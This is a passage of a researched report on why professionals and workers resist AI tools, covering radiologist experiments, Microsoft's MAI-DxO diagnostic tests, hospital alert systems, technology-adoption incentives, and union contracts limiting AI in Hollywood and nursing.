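The best direct evidence on professionals and AI comes from an experiment with 227 radiologists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had them read chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The study measured accuracy against the judgments of five experienced chest radiologists, who also saw the history.

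The AI alone came closer to that standard than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did pay attention to the estimates, since the gap between their own and the AI's shrank by 18%. Seeing the estimates improved their readings when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but made them worse when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

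Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner, using a formula for how someone combines two pieces of evidence:

log(new odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before seeing the AI)

For the ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an estimate that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in similar patients without it. The odds should rise to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. A radiologist with a b of 0.5 would multiply the odds by only about 2.4, the square root of six, and arrive at 38%.

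The numbers in this example are invented, but the radiologists did make this kind of mistake. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. When both reflected the same faint shadow, the AI's estimate added little, but the radiologists counted it as new evidence. In the model, giving the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, while double counting can make a reading worse than it would be without the AI.

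Some signs suggest that the radiologists were not protecting their jobs. Agarwal and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group a chance to win $120 for accurate answers, and the AI's effect on that group's readings did not differ significantly from its effect on the others'. In a survey at the end, only 16% called the AI inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. But $120 is very little compared with a radiologist's career earnings, and nothing in the experiment affected whether a hospital would buy the software.

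A simpler explanation is that people give too little weight to almost any advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people to guess the dates of historical events and then showed them someone else's guess. Participants stayed too close to their first answers, even though the advice didn't come from a machine and no one's job was at stake.

The results don't fully support either side of the dispute over radiology. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who uses AI. That weakens the case for what the profession prefers, which is for AI to assist a radiologist on every scan. But the experiment also supports radiologists' claim to have information that the AI lacks, and it suggests that training them to combine that information with the AI's output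 could make AI assistance worthwhile.

### The same advice under two labels

Researchers can detect prejudice against AI more directly by changing only the label on a piece of work. Gaube and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI Say*, where doctors rated advice on a set of chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. The 138 radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but the 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine did not.

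Self-interest could explain this, because radiologists make their living reading X-rays, which is only a small part of the other doctors' work. Experience could also explain it, since radiologists had used more of the disappointing software of earlier years. Their low opinion of the AI did not protect them from wrong advice, which made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried.

People with no medical job to lose also judge AI more harshly. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed more than 2,000 members of the public the same medical advice. Some were told it came from a doctor, some from an AI, and some from a doctor using AI. Readers found the advice less reliable and less empathetic whenever they were told AI was involved.

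But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that ordinary people often gave more weight to an algorithm's forecast than to another person's. National security professionals gave little weight to either, which made their own forecasts less accurate. Professionals may therefore resist an AI's advice partly because they resist advice in general.

None of these studies varied job threat, so none can isolate its effect. In an experiment that did, a hospital could guarantee the jobs of a randomly chosen half of its radiologists, then ask all of them to judge the same software. If the guaranteed half gave higher scores, the difference would be the effect of the threat. Until someone runs such an experiment, executives who dismiss a doctor's criticism as self-interest are guessing about the doctor's motive.

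### How Microsoft tested its own system

Like professionals, vendors have both knowledge and a stake in the outcome, but their bias favors the tools. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the answer. The journal *Science* published the study.

An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how the test works. Microsoft took 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and gave each file to a language model called the Gatekeeper. Doctors and AI systems started with a short description of the patient, then had to ask questions and order tests. The Gatekeeper released only the information they asked for and invented a plausible result if they ordered a test whose result was not in the file.

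How far the system beat the doctors depended heavily on what the doctors could consult and which cases they saw.

| Test | MAI-DxO | Doctors | How many times as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, doctors without references | 85% | 20% | 4.3 |
| 2026, journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.7 |
| 2026, journal cases, doctors with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
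| 2026, emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

The 2026 figures come from a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). Microsoft's own announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), led with the comparison of more than four to one. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the 21 doctors in that test could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Few doctors would work on a baffling case without any of these. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with "more than twice as accurate", which matches the fairer test.

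Even the fairer test compared the system with general physicians, but 박, citing TechCrunch, notes that specialists or teams handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. The doctors also had to type questions to a language model, which is normal for an AI but strange for someone used to examining patients. Every journal case contained a disease to find, so the cases cannot be used to measure how often the system would diagnose one in a healthy person.

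These choices exaggerated the system's lead, but it still beat doctors by 33 percentage points on the more typical emergency cases. That result justifies a trial with real patients, and Microsoft has started one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A buyer should want that trial to compare the system with doctors who have their usual colleagues, references and software.

Research by doctors has produced mixed results. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that a group led mainly by academic doctors found that o1, an older OpenAI model, did better than physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. Professional self-interest is unlikely to have led doctors to report that a machine outperformed them.

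Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study with less favorable results for AI. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 cases, and medical students scored each stage. The models often failed to work properly through the range of possible diagnoses. They dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. The two studies need not contradict each other, because a system can name the right disease at the end and still score badly on the steps before it.

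### The sepsis alert

Critics of a tool are sometimes right. Epic, the largest US seller of electronic health records, built an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Clinicians complained that it gave too many false alarms. Few outsiders had tested the alert because Epic kept the details of the model private.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis alert on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The alert fired in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

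Epic's sepsis alert also gave doctors little new information. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it caught only 183 whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. Its accuracy score was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic replied that each hospital has to adjust the alert before using it, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The study also covered only one health system. But Epic revised the model the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, which suggests that the criticism had merit. Protecting their jobs is not a plausible motive for the critics, because the alert does not treat patients.

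### What nurses at Kaiser complain about

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses a different alert to warn of patients who are getting worse. Nurses told KQED, a public broadcaster, in 2024 that it gave false alarms and missed some patients in decline. Kaiser says the alert saves about 500 lives a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses are protesting AI*.

Both could be right. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Kaiser researchers, compared hospitals before and after they introduced the alert. Patients who reached the alert's threshold were about 16% less likely to die within 30 days if the system was in use. Specially trained nurses, working remotely, checked the alerts before contacting the ward. The result therefore reflects both the software and the nurses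 who filtered out its mistakes, so a hospital that bought only the software might save fewer lives.

Some managers answer complaints about quality as if they were complaints about jobs. Becker's Hospital Review quotes a hospital spokesperson who called one critic's remarks "fear-mongering" and promised that the technology would not take jobs. Even if the promise is true, it does not show how often the software is wrong.

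The 2026 complaints at Kaiser are mainly about software that monitors nurses. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses on Kaiser's telephone advice line described pressure to finish calls within 15 minutes. One nurse, fearing a lower performance score, held back from comforting a woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis. In 2024 Kaiser tested an AI that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice, and one nurse said it "would grade us wrong all the time".

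Kaiser told The Markup that it does not use average call time to assess staff and that people review what its tools produce. It declined to answer questions about the tone-scoring AI or to list the systems it uses. Without its records, nobody outside the company can check how often the AI misjudged a call.

The evidence of harm to patients is weaker than the nurses' accounts suggest. The nurses lose contact with patients after a call, so they don't know what happened next. A 2024 request for state records turned up no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times, though a patient who got too little advice might never know it. The nurses' union was also about to negotiate a new contract, so it had a reason to publicise complaints and Kaiser had a reason to play them down.

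The union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,000 nurses in 2024, and two-thirds said their own assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's prediction. The survey result cannot show who was right. A single disagreement in a career was enough to count, and a prediction that always agreed with the nurse would be useless.

More worryingly, Pa Vue, a Kaiser nurse and union representative, reports seeing nurses lose points for acting against the software's recommendation. If employers penalise disagreement, nurses will stop recording it, and the hospital will lose its best source of information about the software's errors. The tool could then look more accurate in the hospital's figures only because staff were following its recommendations more often.

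The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, takes the nurses' side more broadly. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) lists the AI tools a nurse encounters in a day, drawing on focus groups, a workshop and industry sources. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on several real ones, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in a single shift and spends much of it correcting AI-written notes and orders.

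Wells and Park then examine Timpani for scheduling, Oxevision for monitoring patients, and Epic's tools for writing notes. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without saying who is responsible for errors, and that technical accuracy is too narrow a test. They have a point, because a scheduling system can predict staffing needs perfectly and still leave nobody on duty with the authority to change a shift. But focus groups are good for finding kinds of problems and poor for measuring how common they are. Using a composite character makes this limitation harder to see, because readers cannot tell whether Susan's shift is typical or unusually bad.

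### Tests that use expertise and limit bias

According to the American Economic Association's summary of Li's work, research funders need to find ways to use reviewers' expertise without their biases. A hospital or clinic testing AI can do this by dividing the job. Insiders are best at choosing realistic cases and finding errors, while people with less at stake can decide how many errors are acceptable.

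Dr. Lind's clinic could collect its radiologists' reports and the AI's drafts for the same scans. An assistant would put them into one format and remove the names. Radiologists in another region, who do not compete with the clinic, would then score them for a fixed fee. The MYCIN evaluation used a similar blind comparison in 1979. At the end, the clinic should ask the judges to guess which reports came from the AI. If they guess right much more than half the time, they can recognize the AI's style and the blinding has failed.

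The judges should also submit their scores before they talk to each other. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 research projects and then saw other people's scores. The evaluators were more likely to lower their own score after seeing a lower one than to raise it after seeing a higher one. One hostile member could therefore lower a whole committee's scores more than one enthusiast could raise them.

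Blinding is impossible for some products, such as a sedation machine that stands beside the patient, but both sides can still agree in writing on the comparison and the pass mark before the trial begins. Johnson & Johnson and FDA staff were still arguing about the right control group for Sedasys, one such machine, after its main trial ended. The fairest comparison is usually whatever the buyer would do without the product. For the clinic, that means its own radiologists using their normal references and software.

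Where possible, the test should measure patients' later outcomes, because neither a vendor nor a profession can easily dispute them. The clinic could run the software for a year without showing anyone its drafts, then check them against later diagnoses. This would also protect patients while the software is unproven. But it would not show how radiologists would respond to the drafts, and the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that accurate software may not make radiologists more accurate.

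The trial must also be large enough. Suppose the radiologists make serious errors in 2% of their reports and the clinic wants to know whether the AI makes them in 4%. The clinic would need about 1,140 reports from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 200 from each, it would expect about four errors from the radiologists and eight from the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A radiologist who asks for more data may therefore be right about the statistics. The clinic can still make stalling harder by fixing the number of reports in advance and asking Dr. Lind to write down how few errors would persuade her to approve the software.

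## Which incentives and messages change adoption?

Even a well-designed test needs honest reports from people who may lose money if the product passes. An employer or vendor can try to change what those people stand to lose, or what they believe about the product. Researchers have tested both approaches in randomised experiments, but only one experiment measured whether workplaces adopted a new tool. It took place in Pakistani soccer-ball factories and did not involve AI.

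### A bonus for demonstrating a new tool

The city of Sialkot makes about 40% of the world's soccer balls. Workers cut 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons for each ball by pressing a metal die through sheets of artificial leather. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014) describe a die they invented that cuts more pentagons from each sheet. It reduces a firm's total costs by about 1%, a useful saving in an industry where profit margins average 8%.

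In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, its value in cash ($300) to 18 others, and nothing to the remaining 79. They expected most of the 35 to start using it quickly, and planned to study how it spread to competitors. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. But one large firm that had received nothing had bought 32 of the dies, so the die worked in a real factory.

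When the researchers asked owners why they had not adopted the die, the most common answer was that their cutters were unwilling. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece. The die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so they would lose pay while the owner kept the savings on leather. Workers who printed designs on the panels had a similar but weaker reason to object.

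Some workers told their owners that the die did not save money. Atkin and colleagues use a model to show why an owner might act on such a report. The cutter knows how good the die is, and the owner has no better information than the cutter's report. If pay depends only on the number of pieces, the cutter gains by calling a good die useless. The cutter gains by telling the truth if pay also depends on how well the die performs. The large firm that bought 32 dies fits this explanation, because it paid a monthly salary plus a bonus.

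In September 2013 the researchers tested the idea on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded 16 owners of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. They gave the other 15 owners the same reminder and explained why workers might be resisting. At each of these 15 firms, they also offered to pay one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, if the worker showed the owner within a month that he could use the die well.

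| | Bonus offered | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that had not yet adopted the die | 13 | 13 |
| Owners who accepted the offer | 8 | – |
| Firms that adopted the die within six months | 5 | 0 |

NBER's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), a digest from an American economics research organisation, reports that one of the reminder-only firms adopted the die later in the first year. If the bonus had made no difference, there would be about a 2% chance that all five early adopters came from the bonus group. The bonus therefore probably had an effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain because there were so few firms.

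The two bonuses together cost $270, and the median firm stood to save about $493 a month with the die, so the savings would cover the bonuses in less than three weeks. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary from the research centre J-PAL, argues that the bonuses were too small to have worked simply as a subsidy for switching.

The bonus was generous to the workers, though. A cutter who earned $150 a month and worked 10% more slowly would lose $15 a month, so the bonus would cover ten months of slower work. The researchers' data suggest that cutters eventually become almost as fast with the new die as with the old one.

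The bonus also required a demonstration, and an owner who had watched a cutter use the die well would be harder to mislead afterwards. The researchers had also just told these owners that their workers had a reason to resist, which may have made the owners more sceptical of complaints. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of what the owners learned.

The owners could have paid such a bonus themselves. NBER reports that some seem not to have known of other ways to pay their workers, and some worried about upsetting existing arrangements. The researchers concluded that workers need to expect a share of the gains. They tested a narrower claim, because the money came from the researchers and did not depend on what the firm saved. The West Coast dockworkers' fund is a closer example of employers paying for cooperation.

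### What managers plan after hearing about job losses

Messages are cheaper than bonuses, and a vendor can send them to every customer. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of messages on about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain who each supervised at least one person. Most already liked AI. About 70% expected their team to use more of it over the next year, and only 13% expected it mainly to displace workers.

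Each manager watched one of three videos of about two minutes, chosen at random. One summarised evidence that AI makes workers more productive, and another, evidence that it may displace them. The third gave neutral facts about AI companies, such as where they are headquartered. The managers then answered questions about their plans.

| Change compared with the neutral video | Productivity video | Displacement video |
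|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI, and willingness to argue for it | Not significant | 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower |
| Planned staff numbers | Not significant | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs | Not significant | Not significant |

Where the effect was largest, about two-thirds of the managers who saw the displacement video scored below the neutral-video group's average on AI adoption, compared with about half of those who saw the neutral video.

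On average, these managers scaled back their plans for both AI and hiring. The fall in planned staff numbers is surprising, because a manager who now saw AI as a cheap replacement for staff should have planned to use more AI and hire fewer people, while one who wanted to protect the team should have planned to use less AI and keep hiring. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the news made managers want to keep things as they were. Managers who had expected to hire the most also reduced their AI plans the most, which fits that explanation. The fall in staffing plans came mainly from the American managers.

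After the displacement video, managers also saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, and the two changes contributed about equally to their loss of interest. This is some evidence that a threat to jobs can lower people's opinion of a technology. But the managers were judging AI in general rather than a product they had tested, and the jobs at risk may have been their employees' rather than their own, so a hospital could not use this result to dismiss a radiologist's complaint that an AI product misses fractures.

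The productivity video probably had little effect overall because most managers had already heard about AI's productivity benefits. Among managers whose teams seldom used AI, however, the video raised willingness to argue for it by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. A message about productivity may therefore work better on newcomers than on teams that use AI every week.

All these results are intentions that managers stated minutes after watching a video. Nobody checked whether they later bought less software or hired fewer people. Some managers may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If so, the productivity video should have made the answers more positive. It did not, but the answers were already so positive that they had little room to rise.

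The experiment shows that news of job losses can reduce support for AI. It did not test whether a reassuring message would increase support, because none of the videos included a promise that jobs were safe.

### What workers withhold from an AI that could replace them

Workers can also resist an AI system while their employer is still building it. For instance, a company might train a customer-service system on recordings of its best staff, who can partly control how much of their skill the recordings capture.

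*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) studied 1,039 full-time US workers. More than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients that their employer had not written down. The researchers showed every worker a two-minute video about AI doing office tasks such as answering customers and filing expenses. For a randomly chosen group, the video also explained that AI can learn these tasks from records of people doing them.

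| What the researchers measured | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Unwillingness to share skills, documents or messages with the employer | 35% higher |
| Plans to work more slowly, do worse work or avoid monitored systems | 19% higher, but not statistically significant |
| Letting the researchers train an AI on today's survey answers | 3% lower, borderline significant |
| Payment demanded for a longer survey to train an AI | $13 higher, but not statistically significant |

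These percentages are relative, so a 35% increase could mean a rise from 20% of workers to 27%. The first row combines five kinds of sharing, such as giving a recorded demonstration or handing over personal AI prompts. Only one of the five showed a statistically significant difference on its own.

The researchers also reminded some workers that they might use other people's answers if the workers asked too much for the longer survey. Among these workers, those who had heard the explanation asked for only about $4 more than those who had not. The estimates are too uncertain to rely on, but they suggest that people find it hard to charge more for their knowledge when someone else can supply it.

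Most of these questions were hypothetical, but a later draft, from March 2026, reports a test with real money and a stronger result. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 971 people from the survey site Prolific could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey data. Of those who learned that AI systems can train on such data, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. These people earn money by answering surveys, so an AI that imitates their answers is a real competitor. Still, turning down $10 is much easier than refusing an employer.

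### Why selling your own data can leave you worse off

Cullen and colleagues also built a model of who gains when AI learns from workers. In an illustration with invented numbers, Ada and Ben handle insurance claims for the same company and know the same things. Each does $100,000 worth of work a year, and neither has another job to go to. If the company records either of them for a year, it can build an AI that does $120,000 worth of work a year at each desk, with or without a worker.

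Next year's pay depends on bargaining. In this example, each worker gets half of what the company would lose without them:

pay = ½ × (what the company earns with the worker − what it earns without the worker)

Without AI, the company would lose $100,000 if Ada left, so she earns half of that, $50,000 a year. Once AI arrives, the same rule gives very different results depending on who owns the records.

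If the company owns them, the AI stays when Ada leaves. Her desk produces $120,000 with or without her, so her pay next year is ½ × (120,000 − 120,000) = 0.

Once Ada and Ben understand this, they have a reason to hide what they know. Suppose hiding is free and they both hide everything. The AI learns nothing, so they each earn $50,000 next year. But they also produce nothing this year, so the company, expecting this, pays them nothing. Real workers could hide only part of what they know. Hiding also protects them only if they both do it. If Ben reveals everything, the AI can learn it all from him.

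If each worker owns their own records, Ada can take hers when she leaves, but the company still has Ben's, which are just as good. The two desks produce $240,000 with or without her, so her pay next year is again zero. Ben's is zero too, because each worker weakened the other's position by selling their records.

Ada and Ben do earn more this year, because the company wants two competing sellers. If it hired only Ada now, hers would be the only records. Without her next year, the company would have no AI and only Ben's $100,000 of work, so she could demand ½ × (240,000 − 100,000) = $70,000. Hiring Ben as well saves the company that $70,000, and he gets half of it, $35,000, on top of his usual $50,000. The same is true for Ada, so each earns $85,000 this year.

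If Ada and Ben own the records jointly, the company cannot use a deal with one to weaken the other's bargaining position. If the talks fail, it has no workers and no AI, and loses the whole $240,000. Ada and Ben therefore get $120,000 next year, or $60,000 each.

| Arrangement (in thousands of dollars) | Each worker, this year | Each worker, next year | Each worker, both years | Company, both years |
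|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Company owns the records, workers reveal everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | 340 |
| Company owns the records, workers hide everything | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Each worker owns their own records | 85 | 0 | 85 | 270 |
| Workers own the records jointly | 50 | 60 | 110 | 220 |

Individual ownership would be even worse for the workers if a third worker knew the same things. The company would still have two competing sellers if it left one worker out, so it would have no reason to pay extra this year. Each worker would earn $50,000 over the two years, half as much as with no AI.

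The company does best if the workers never find out what the records are for. If they do find out and start hiding what they know, the company would earn more by agreeing to joint ownership, or even by promising not to build the AI. An employer therefore gains more from an honest deal when its workers are more likely to learn the truth.

In the survey, about two-thirds of workers liked the idea of owning and selling their own data, a policy that can backfire in the model. Fewer than half liked joint ownership.

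The result depends on how similar the workers' knowledge is. If Ada's and Ben's records taught the AI different things, and each set of records was worth $60,000 at each desk, Ada and Ben would each earn $40,000 next year under individual ownership instead of nothing. The model also assumes that workers who own data jointly always agree on how to divide the money. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements could be a serious problem when some workers' data is worth much more than others'. US law is another obstacle because it generally gives employees no explicit right to the data they produce at work.

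### Help that nobody asked for

The way a tool offers help can also put people off. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 full-time US workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. In some versions the workers asked for help, and in others the helper offered it first. The workers then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for how threatened they felt.

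| Helper | Threat score when the worker asked | Threat score when the helper offered first |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Workers found unrequested help more threatening than help they had asked for, whether it came from ChatGPT or a colleague. Harari and Amir explain that an unrequested offer can imply that people cannot manage alone, which threatens their view of themselves as good at their job. ChatGPT was more threatening than the colleague when workers had asked for help, but the two scores did not differ significantly when they had not, so people's dislike of unrequested help is not specific to AI.

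A second experiment, with 571 workers, tested whether asking permission makes an assistant less threatening. An imaginary PowerPoint assistant either waited for a request (threat score 2.47), offered to help and asked whether to proceed (2.93), or produced a draft without asking (2.84). Asking permission did not reduce the threat, apparently because the offer itself suggested that the worker needed help.

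People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help or use the tool again. But the researchers did not assign the feeling of threat at random, so people who disliked the tool for some other reason may have rated it badly on everything. The effects were also small. Workers' average willingness to accept ChatGPT's help was 5.43 when they had asked for it and 4.91 when they had not.

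### Would licensed professionals react in the same way?

None of these experiments tested licensed professionals on their own work, and most measured what people said they would do.

| Experiment | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Atkin and colleagues | 31 soccer-ball firms and their cutters and printers | Behaviour: whether firms used the die |
| Merritt and colleagues | About 2,000 US and British managers | Stated plans |
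| Cullen and colleagues | 1,039 US workers, and 971 people in the later draft | Mostly stated plans at first; later, a real choice about $10 |
| Harari and Amir | 1,332 US workers in two experiments | Reactions to an imagined situation |

The soccer-ball study has the best measure of behaviour, but the cutters had much less to lose than many professionals do. They kept their jobs and could expect to regain most of their speed. The average US radiologist earns about $43,000 a month. If software permanently reduced that income by 10%, a bonus of one month's pay would cover the loss for only ten months. A professional would probably want payments that continue as long as the loss does.

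The researchers in Sialkot also knew that the die saved leather, because they could count the pentagons cut from each sheet. A hospital testing an AI product does not yet know whether the product is safe, so a bonus for adopting it could encourage doctors to approve a bad one. US anti-kickback law can also make it a crime for a vendor to pay doctors to choose products that public insurance covers. It would be safer for the hospital to pay Dr. Lind for her time on a trial, whatever she concludes, and to decide separately how to share any savings.

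News about displacement might affect professionals less than it affected the managers, because many have heard it before. Radiologists have been hearing since 2016 that AI will replace them. Unrequested help might affect them more, since a radiologist's reputation depends far more on reading scans than on making slides. Harari and Amir asked all their participants, including a dentist and an architect, to imagine the same presentation.

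Professionals could withhold knowledge. A doctor has to keep adequate notes for the patient's sake, but has no duty to explain their reasoning to a company that is training an AI. Some professionals would find it harder than Ada and Ben to arrange joint ownership of their data. Hospital doctors with a union could bargain together over their records, but self-employed radiologists who agreed on a common price for theirs might break the competition law that stops them from bargaining jointly over fees.

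## What limits on AI have unions and licensing bodies won?

Hollywood's writers and actors already bargain collectively over how studios use their work to train AI. Their contracts, and those of several groups of US nurses, mostly give workers notice, a meeting or a payment, and seldom guarantee anyone a job. Licensing laws can go further, because a state can ban a company from selling a product there.

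### Hollywood's writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America, the union for US film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, studios may use AI but may not count it as a writer, so Showbiz411's headline *A.I. Banned* overstated the result. If a studio gives a writer a script that AI drafted, it must disclose this and pay and credit the writer as if the draft did not exist. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so without this rule they could have AI write a bad first draft and pay a person the lower rate to fix it. The guild also kept the right to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

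The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days the same year. One of its main concerns was the *digital replica*, a computer-made copy of an actor's voice or appearance. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a studio needs an actor's signed consent to make a replica on set. If the studio then uses the replica in new scenes in the same film, it generally pays for the days the actor would have needed to perform them, so it has little reason to use a replica just to save on wages.

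*Synthetic performers* are harder to deal with because they look like real people but copy nobody in particular, so there is no one to ask for consent. In 2023 the studios agreed to notify the union and bargain before using one in place of an actor. If a studio broke that agreement, an arbitrator could award money but could not order the studio to remove the synthetic performer from the film.

Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026 for four years instead of the usual three. The main changes on AI appear in the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

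| Subject | What the 2026 contracts added |
|---|---|
| Training AI on scripts and performances | Written notice when a studio licenses them to an AI company, and talks about payment if the union asks |
| Synthetic performers | No use in a human role unless the figure brings "significant additional value"; damages can exceed an actor's pay |
| Dubbing into other languages | Actors must consent to the use of a replica, for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
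| Strikes | No use of an actor's replica where the actor could have refused the work |

The change to damages matters because a studio could otherwise expect to profit from a violation. Suppose a synthetic performer saves a studio $20,000 in wages, and the union has an even chance of proving a violation. If the studio could lose no more than those wages, it would expect to pay $10,000 and still be $10,000 ahead.

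The union had been expected to ask for more. Under a proposal known as the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood, a studio using a synthetic performer would have paid an actor's wage into a fund. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that this was a nonstarter because studios were not yet using such performers. The contract does not define "significant additional value", although a producer must also show that the synthetic performer adds something a replica of a real actor could not. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects a dispute to take about a month. He thinks the delay will deter producers, but it might not deter those who plan a month ahead.

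The strike clause may prove the most valuable. New York's printers lost much of their bargaining power once the Daily News found it could publish without them, and studios with a library of replicas could have weakened actors' bargaining power in a similar way. But the clause covers only replicas of real performers.

Neither union won a fixed share of what studios earn by licensing work for AI training. The actors' notice rule applies only when a studio sells a licence to an unrelated company for a publicly available system, so it would not cover a studio that trained its own private system. More than 90% of the actors who voted approved the deal, but only about 19% of those eligible voted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

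### Nurses in Pittsburgh and the Bronx

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh approved a three-year contract on 26 October 2026, eleven days after 99% voted to authorise a strike. Goldstein (2026) reported in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. AI was one of many issues, and the union, which represents about 1,500 nurses there, also won average raises of nearly 16% and higher staffing levels.

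A staffing ratio is easier to enforce than a promise to respect nurses' judgement, because both sides can count nurses and patients. If the ratio holds, the hospital can't use software that saves each nurse an hour to justify putting fewer nurses on a ward. But a ratio doesn't protect nurses who have no assigned patients.

In early 2026, nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, struck for 41 days and won AI safeguards in their contract for the first time, according to their union, NYSNA. Twelve of the hospital's nurses did *utilisation review*, which means reading patients' charts and making the case to insurers that the care was medically necessary. On 28 May the hospital wrote to the twelve that it would eliminate their jobs, which ended on 12 July.

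The New York State Nurses Association said in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) that Montefiore was replacing twelve nurses with AI-powered software from Datavant. The union warned that complicated cases might be dropped, leaving surgeries without insurers' approval. Marilyn Shuler, one of the twelve, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, asked the hospital to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review and use AI to support nurses.

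Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading". A spokesperson told the Bronx Times (*Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*) that the software was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". One nurse said managers had told her that "someone" would click on the relevant notes in a chart and send them to the insurer, but had not made clear whether that meant a nurse or a machine.

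The contract did not forbid the layoffs, but if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, it requires Montefiore to meet the union to "avoid those impacts" (Hughes, 2026, *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*). The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, saying no such meeting took place. Montefiore's executives say the clause may not apply because they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses.

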